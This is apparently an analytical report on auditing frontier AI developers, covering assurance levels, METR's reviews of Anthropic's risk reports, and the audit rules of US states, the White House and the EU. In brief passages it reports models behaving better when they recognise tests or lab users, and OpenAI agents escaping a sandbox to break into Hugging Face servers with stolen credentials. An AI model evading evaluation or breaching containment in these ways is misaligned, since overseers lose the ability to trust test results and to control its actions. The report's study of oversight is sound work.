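Interviews matter more in a safety audit than in a security audit, because a log can record who opened a file but not why a team decided that a worrying test result was harmless. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, own shares that would fall in value, or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow. The company's lawyers may worry that a record of a known and neglected danger would help someone sue for negligence. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Private interviews and firm protection for whistleblowers would help employees speak openly.

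Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commission compliance reviews when the paper appeared.

### Auditing the whole company

The proposal from Brundage and colleagues is broader. Their auditor would check a developer's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A developer with a weak framework could therefore meet every commitment in it and still get a bad report.

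They want auditors to look at the whole company because risk depends on how three things interact: digital systems, computing hardware and the way people make decisions. A model can also do harm without ever being released, for instance if staff use it to write the company's own software. Judging OpenAI's unreleased models by its SOC 2 badge would be one abstraction error, and an auditor at Developer B could commit several others:

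- *Judging the product by the model.* An auditor asks the bare model to help plan a cyberattack, and it refuses. In the finished product the same model can search the web and run programs, and a user gets the same help by splitting the request into harmless-looking steps.
- *Judging the company by its products.* The public chatbot passes every test. Meanwhile a stronger model that only employees use has access to the company's code, with fewer safeguards.
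- *Judging security by the software.* The rules on who may open the weights are excellent, but the files sit in a rented data centre where the landlord's technicians can reach the machines.
- *Judging decisions by the written procedure.* The framework lets the safety team block a release. In practice the team receives the test results the evening before the launch, when a veto would be very difficult.

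These examples are hypothetical, but none requires anyone to lie to the auditor, and each partial finding is true. Auditing the whole company would solve this problem but is expensive, so Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may focus on one area as long as the audits together cover everything.

They also want auditors to state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and the conclusion to lapse when a condition no longer holds. Under this rule, Developer B's move of its weights to a new storage cluster would have ended the finding or required the auditor to return. Slow-changing matters such as governance would be examined periodically, each new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and software would monitor whatever changes from day to day.

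### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand attempts at deception.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for advanced AI generally. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on trust and looks at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, would rely on even fewer assumptions and cover the full range of systems, processes and risks.

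AAL-1 and AAL-2 are not simply weaker or stronger than a SOC 2 Type 2 report:

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over the systems in the description | Mainly a particular AI system | AI systems and risks across the company |
| Standard | Trust Services Criteria | The developer's claims and policies, regulations and best practice | The same as AAL-1 |
| Evidence | Records from the whole period, usually a sample | Largely what the company provides | More confidential material, with less reliance on the company's statements |
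| Expertise | Accounting and information security | AI evaluation, safety, security and governance | The same as AAL-1 |
| Readiness | Routine | Best current practice | Near-term goal |

SOC 2 has stricter rules of evidence than AAL-1. An AAL-1 auditor may accept more of what the company provides, but understands the models and examines questions that SOC 2 leaves out. A SOC 2 report that included the training cluster would tell a reader more about the risk of weight theft than an AAL-1 audit of a chatbot would, but almost nothing about whether the chatbot could help build a weapon. The "limited" assurance of AAL-1 is not equivalent to accountants' limited assurance, because the two scales measure confidence in different claims.

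At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company, which ordinary audits do not promise. If Developer B forged its access log skilfully, its SOC 2 auditor would probably count the forged entries and find them in order. To rule out a secret model, an auditor would need a way to account for all the company's computing power, including machines it rented under another name. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, and using AI to summarise information the company cannot share directly. The auditor would then have to trust the AI that wrote the summary.

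### An internal audit team

A developer could also set up an internal audit team, as banks and large listed companies commonly do. Its members would be employees who report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. They could review test results the same week they appear, without the developer having to share more confidential information with an outsider.

Homewood and colleagues see internal compliance reviews as a complement to outside ones. An internal team knows the company better, and if it goes first, the company can fix the easy problems before paying for an outside review. But the team may lack an outsider's independence and experience of risk management. Its members work for the developer and may own shares in it, so they could lose money if a finding delayed a profitable release. Having the team report to the board protects its members only if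 the board is willing to hear about problems.

The strongest argument for an internal team is that it can catch problems sooner. Suppose Developer B has promised to finish certain tests before it releases a model. An outside reviewer who comes once a year may find in November that the company broke this promise in March. An internal auditor could check on the morning of the launch whether the tests were finished and tell the board before the release. The outside reviewer could then repeat a random selection of the internal team's checks, as the engineering colleges did with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

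### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published several examinations of Anthropic's safety claims that drew on confidential material. METR mainly assesses whether Anthropic's argument that a risk is low is sound, rather than checking each of the company's promises, so these are not compliance reviews in the sense that Homewood and colleagues intend.

The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received both the full draft and the version with confidential passages removed, so it could see what would be withheld from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable against a developer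 that tried to game the review.

In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found most of the evidence clearly presented but several steps of the reasoning weak. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's tests of whether the model behaves as intended. METR thought the results could have been too favourable because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, which suggested that there might be more. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had run the tests would not have found these weaknesses.

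METR (2026) was harsher in May about another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

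In both reviews, METR gave weight to what had happened since the model's release. It would have been less confident in its assessment of sabotage risk if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of wide use are evidence about how dangerous a model is, which METR was judging, although a lack of known incidents is poor evidence that a control works. But this evidence arrives only after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

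METR published two versions of each of these 2026 reviews, one of Anthropic's original report and one of a revised text, and recommends the first. Accountants normally settle corrections with the client before they issue a report, so a SOC 2 reader does not see what the client first got wrong. METR's practice is better for outsiders. However, METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

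The next report raised a question much closer to compliance, because Anthropic's framework contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

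METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible if the central estimate was right, but it gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported, and only someone with both versions could have noticed. This discrepancy is the most useful finding that METR's access has produced for outsiders so far.

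It also shows why a threshold is hard to audit even when it contains a number. An auditor can establish whether a leaver's account was closed within three days, but nobody can establish whether research is going 1.97 or 2.03 times as fast as before, because the answer depends on how one measures progress. A developer could make such a promise easier to audit by committing to act when the upper end of its estimate reached two, or when an outside evaluator thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed.

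### The assessment of AI-accelerated research

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the investigation between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

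METR's access went far beyond what a SOC 2 auditor would request. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling it unprecedented. METR saw figures on several stages of training and the computing power each used, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave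 figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Such a wide range would be of little use in a SOC 2 report, where the auditor has to decide whether controls met the criteria, but here it is more honest than a verdict. Even the low end, 1.3, would mean that Anthropic's models were improving faster than in the earlier period, and METR's staff could explain which assumptions produced each figure.

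Outsiders cannot follow all of that explanation, because Anthropic had the right to remove any confidential information before publication and used it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

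Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions. A detailed account of how a leading developer speeds up its research could help others do the same, which would defeat much of the purpose of measuring the danger. But a company that can redact evidence for this reason could also remove it because it was embarrassing, and readers of the public version could not tell the difference. METR's right to describe the redactions is only a partial safeguard, because METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check.

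METR's access in the investigation probably went beyond AAL-1 and towards AAL-2, because it spent weeks with internal data instead of relying on a finished report. The investigation fell well short on breadth, since it dealt with one source of risk at one company and did not cover, for example, the security of the weights. It also depended on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. METR could not have compelled the company to hand over files, and Anthropic could decline to repeat the exercise.

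Anthropic seems to want more of this work for now. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it also lists Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among its evaluators. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic wrote that evaluators inside the company could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, which is what a compliance review does. It added that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

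## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits of AI developers

Anthropic chose its own evaluators and can stop inviting them. Two developments in 2026 gave outside audits a firmer basis. In July, Illinois passed a detailed law requiring the largest AI developers to commission an outside audit every year, starting in 2028. In September, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. They are due to do so this month, but the terms of their promise specify almost nothing else.

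### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fills two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its text, under which each company should set up four layers of control:

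- Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
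- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The outside auditor's task resembles that of a SOC 2 Type 2 auditor, who judges whether controls operated effectively. But the accord contains nothing like the Trust Services Criteria, so the auditor could only compare the controls with the company's own intentions. A company that intended to run a single test for biological risks, and ran it, could get a clean result.

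The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers gives the government, customers or the public a right to see the findings, or sets how often the auditor must return. If a company ignored a bad report, only its directors, its staff and the auditor it had hired would be sure to know.

The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which fined Facebook for breaking its privacy promises. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says legislators might eventually turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start".

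### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committee should also meet by then to review compliance, though the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

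Each company will therefore hire its auditor a month before it must settle the standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The auditor could help by pointing out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But it could also be compromised if it helps write the standards and then judges the company against them. The accountants' rules forbid an auditor to run a control and then judge it, but the accord does not.

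Even a diligent auditor could not report quickly on whether the controls work. If the standards take effect on 31 January and the auditor tests the controls over three months, roughly the shortest usual period for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, testing will end in late April and the report will follow some weeks later. An earlier report could cover little more than the controls' design. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

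In September the outsider was to assess whether the company's controls worked, but the White House's December statement refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different job. An accountant with some technical help could do much of the work of assessing controls. Monitoring model safety requires people who can test a model and judge whether it is dangerous, and few firms have them. Nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor either, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor.

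### The objection from Schellman

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord also calls for independent assessments without defining who qualifies to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole. Two developers could then keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai's examples include a firm that evaluates controls it helped design, and an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, which leads customers to mistake a limited finding for approval of the whole system.

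Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from such rules. Requiring accreditation would shut out some of its competitors, perhaps including small research groups that understand the models better than Schellman does. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

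The commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Desai's remedies, but the objection is correct. The accord's clause on outside assessment uses the word "independent" without defining it. Accenture, for example, could probably serve as Anthropic's evaluator despite their large joint investment. A university laboratory or a one-person consultancy could probably serve too.

### Illinois, California and Virginia

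State legislatures have gone into more detail. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* names Illinois, California and Virginia as the states that acted in 2026. The Coalition's enthusiasm is to be expected, since it campaigns for such laws, offered input on the wording in Illinois and testified for the California bills. According to its summary, only Illinois requires a developer to undergo an audit. California is preparing rules for auditors. Under Virginia's HB 797, a legislative commission is to study how the state might license auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

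The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to *large frontier developers*. These are developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the definition is based on computing power rather than ability, a company above the revenue threshold would not be covered if it built a very capable model with fewer operations.

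### What an Illinois auditor must examine

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework for *catastrophic risk*. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors and managing risks from models that only its own staff use.

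One of the ten is how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or alteration by outsiders and its own employees. SOC 2 lets a company leave those weights out of the audit, as Developer A did with its training cluster. In Illinois, a developer's framework must cover the subject, and the auditor must check whether the developer followed it. But the Act does not say how strong the protection must be. If the framework promised only quarterly access reviews and the developer carried them out, the auditor could find that it had complied even if a crime syndicate could steal the weights.

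The audit is therefore mainly a compliance review, and its weakness is that the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. The Act also strengthens the incentive to promise little, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. It limits this somewhat by requiring the framework to cover the ten subjects and the developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

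Section 10 also bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This rule could matter more than the framework requirement. The audit covers the whole section, so the auditor has to consider this rule too. The auditor may also see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. METR found that Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was firmer than its confidential one. An Illinois auditor who found such a difference would have to ask whether it was material. Nobody had a legal duty to ask that about the August report.

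### Who may do the Illinois audit

The Act addresses part of Desai's objection. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such experts or bringing them in from an evaluation group. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result.

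Under these rules, the developer still picks the auditor and can hire the same one every year, so the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. The Act doesn't require auditors to hold a licence, impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers, or provide for an inspector to repeat some of the work. It also doesn't make clear whether a business partnership counts as a financial interest "in" the other party. Anthropic could argue that Accenture owns none of its shares and that joint spending on evaluation isn't such an interest, while a critic could reply that the rule exists to prevent this kind of dependence.

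Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants have detailed standards under that name for auditing company accounts. AI safety has no settled equivalent, so the first auditors will largely decide what the phrase means. An auditor who read a sample of 25 documents and another who spent weeks with internal data might both claim to have met the requirement.

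The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, much as Homewood and colleagues suggest for compliance reviews. The Act protects interviews less well. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it does not cover reports to the auditor. An employee who reveals a problem in an audit interview would have to rely on other laws or on the company's goodwill. Legislators could fix this by adding the auditor to the list of protected recipients.

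### Who reads the Illinois report, and what failure costs

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, list the people who did the audit and their conflicts of interest, and describe their method and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, which makes the report far more open than a SOC 2 report.

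The developer redacts the report. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy. They may ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. The officials who would have to decide whether to sue may therefore not be entitled to see the passages they would need to make that decision. Another part of the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to receive one sometimes.

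A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. The Act does not let anyone block a release because of a bad audit. A published finding that a company had broken its safety promises would probably hurt the company more than the fine, because customers and journalists could read the finding.

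The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act's duty to have and follow a framework starts on the same day, so no audit covering a full year of compliance can finish before 2029. The Act requires the developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it doesn't state what period the audit must cover or when the auditor must deliver the report. The White House accord has a similar but larger gap.

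A developer may be able to avoid a separate Illinois audit by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document, which the state can accept if it requires substantially equivalent outside audits and incident reporting. The accord would not qualify, because it does not require incident reporting and its audit clause is much looser.

### What California and New York do and do not require

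California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in 2025 but does not require outside audits. According to CalMatters' summary of the law, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that covers the use of outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must disclose to what extent, if any, outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before they passed the bill.

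New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours to an office within the state's financial regulator, but they do not have to hire an auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts both laws, and parts of the EU's AI Act, with the independent verification that Illinois added. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also identifies the yearly audit as the difference between the Illinois Act and the two laws it mostly copies.

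*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by lead author Scott Singer and twelve others, is the most thorough recent work on how to carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. This makes the state the verifier, rather than a private auditor. The report argues that California needs measures beyond this law and should strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the supply of people and organisations able to check a developer.

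The writers also say that one of California's first choices is how detailed the frameworks should be. A later audit law would achieve little if the state had already accepted vague ones. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California emergency office that receives the incident reports, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. These organisations have an interest in the rules, which is a reason to read the recommendations with some care, although the writers call for more checking of developers.

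California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that would check whether AI systems comply with state law. The bill, as published on GovBuddy, requires the agency to report the groups' findings to the legislature, and each designated organisation to report every year, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The deadline for the register is 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. Once it is operating, only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits in California.

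California has begun to decide who may audit AI developers before requiring any audits, whereas Illinois required audits first. Illinois developers will need auditors a year before California must have its register in place. The register could eventually make it easier to find a competent firm and to remove a bad one. It could also reduce the already small supply of auditors if the definition of an audit covers the work of research groups such as METR and the paperwork deters them.

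### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

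The code's main provision for outsiders covers tests of models, not audits of the company. Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. It can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is understandable while so few groups can do the work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators relaxes the rule just when more models need testing.

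A signatory has to set a *security goal* that names the kinds of attacker it intends to stop, including insiders, and then protect its weights accordingly. The code lists measures such as security reviews by independent outsiders and regular attempts to break in, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same aim. An earlier draft set a minimum of RAND's level 3, which is enough to stop crime syndicates and insiders. The final code lets the developer choose the goal, but the goal has to name an attacker, which a SOC 2 report does not have to do. The code does not require a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate.

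Developers mostly check for themselves, at least once a year, whether they are following their own frameworks. The code calls for internal assurance, with outside assurance "as appropriate". The results go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office also handles enforcement. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the fines are for breaking the Act, so failing to hire an outside evaluator would matter mainly as evidence that a developer had neglected its legal duties. A regulator with these powers may get more from a developer than an Illinois auditor could, if it has enough skilled staff to use them.

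### American defence contracts

A government can also require audits as a customer. The Pentagon now requires some AI developers to obtain security certification under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which applies to defence contractors in general. The requirement depends on the information a contractor handles, not on whether it builds AI. A contractor that holds sensitive but unclassified defence information usually needs Level 2, which means meeting 110 security requirements from NIST. Some contractors may assess themselves. Under the programme's published schedule, the Pentagon began requiring certification by an outside assessor for many new contracts in November 2026. The certificate lasts three years, and an executive must confirm each year that the company still complies.

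CMMC's list of requirements is firmer than SOC 2's, and a company without the certificate cannot win the contract. A company that lies about its compliance also risks a fraud suit. But a CMMC assessment, like a SOC 2 audit, can leave out a separate training cluster, because the assessor examines the systems that hold the government's information. Purchases of ordinary off-the-shelf products are exempt.

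In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to build the framework into its contracting rules. The framework must cover dangers such as theft, tampering and corrupted training data. It does not appear to bind contractors yet, but it could become the first American requirement for developers to protect model weights to a standard they did not write themselves. Neither the framework nor the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would involve an audit of whether a developer follows its safety policy.

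### The instruments compared

The table leaves out California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797, which concern auditors and place no audit duty on developers.

| | White House accord | Illinois Act | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | CMMC Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is examined | The six signatories | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | No audit; large developers must disclose | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Defence contractors with sensitive unclassified information |
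| Criteria | The company's own controls | Section 10 of the Act and the developer's own framework | None for an audit | The code and the developer's own framework and security goal | 110 NIST security requirements |
| By whom | An "auditor or evaluator", not defined | A competent third party that the developer chooses | Nobody outside, unless the developer or the state decides to check | Qualified outside evaluators for model tests, with exceptions | An authorised outside assessor, or the contractor itself for some contracts |
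| How often | Not stated; hire by 31 December 2026 | Every year from 2028 | No schedule | As part of assessing a model's risks | Every three years, with a yearly confirmation |
| Who sees the result | The board committee | The state and the public, with redactions | The public sees the developer's own documents | The AI Office; the public may see a summary | The Pentagon |
| What follows from failure | No stated penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Fines of similar size for breaking the disclosure duties | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | No contract |

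## The argument for relying on certification, premise by premise

Legislators in Illinois and the companies that signed the White House accord are counting on outside audits to give people reliable information. The argument for relying on these audits is that a clean report from an independent audit of a developer's whole organisation gives outsiders good reason to believe that its safety practices are sound. Sound practices here are ones that keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low, which takes more than having practices and following them.

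The argument has five premises:

1. Sound practices show in an organisation's controls.
2. The criteria are good enough to tell sound practices from unsound ones.
3. The finding is still true when somebody relies on it.
4. The auditor sees what matters, and nobody deceives the auditor.
5. Readers conclude only what the report supports.

A clean report is weak evidence of sound practices if developers with unsound practices can easily get one. Suppose half of all developers have sound practices, and nine in ten of those would get a clean report. If six in ten unsound developers would also get one, a clean report should raise a reader's confidence that a developer is sound only from 50% to 60%. If just one in ten would, that confidence should rise to 90%. The premises don't have to hold perfectly, but each failure gives unsound developers another way to get a clean report, or readers another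 way to draw the wrong conclusion from one.

### Good procedures and dangerous models

A developer can run every test it promised, record every approval and still release a very dangerous model if nobody thought to test for the danger. An audit of controls examines the developer's process, so passing one doesn't show that the model is safe, which is what the public cares about.

This could happen even at a careful company. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. A developer's own testers do work at an AI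 lab, so they could follow the procedure exactly and still record results that were slightly too good. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

The best reply is that nobody can observe a catastrophe before it happens, so people who want evidence before a release have to look at models' test results and at how the company works. Many failures also start with ordinary carelessness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

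An auditor of controls could hardly have predicted that the agents would try this, but isolating a test environment is a control, and an auditor could have checked it before the agents got out. Greg Casar (2026), a congressman who questioned OpenAI about the incidents it disclosed that month, wrote that its answers revealed "improper sandboxing", meaning that the company had not isolated its agents properly. Casar is a critic of OpenAI and was summarising its answers in his own words.

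The premise therefore holds better for bad reports than for clean ones, so outsiders should give bad reports more weight. A company that can't show who approved a release or whether its test environment was sealed probably has unsound practices. But when a company can show both, its model may still be dangerous for a reason that nobody there has considered.

### Whether the criteria are good enough

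Developers write many of their own criteria, and the science behind them is young. As Homewood and colleagues point out, OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative" in its first safety framework, from 2023. It also warned that it would keep refining them. OpenAI was honest about this, but an auditor who has to decide whether a model crossed a threshold needs to know where the threshold was on the day of the release.

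Homewood and colleagues also note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Suppose Developer B's framework lets it release any model that adds little to the risk from models already on the market. If Developer A releases a riskier model in June, Developer B can release a model in July that its framework would have ruled out in May, and its auditor would have to report that it complied. Every developer could get a clean report while the industry became more dangerous.

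One remedy, which Brundage and colleagues support, is to let auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming that the company met the ones it preferred. This would remove most of the incentive to promise little, but it would also make the result depend more on who did the audit. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a leading AI model involves, so developers could choose an auditor whose criteria suited them.

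Auditors' expertise also limits their criteria. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can examine that role's work. Such a team might be nearly as hard to recruit as the developer's own.

Some criteria are more mature than others, though. Security engineers have decades of experience in limiting who can copy a file, so an auditor can apply fairly good criteria to the protection of model weights, provided the company has said which attackers it intends to stop. Criteria for when a model becomes dangerous are only a few years old, and a clean report on those means only that the developer met somebody's current best guess. Starting to audit against them may still be useful, because each audit can expose weaknesses to fix in the next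 version. Accounting standards improved in much the same way, but it took decades.

### How long a finding stays true

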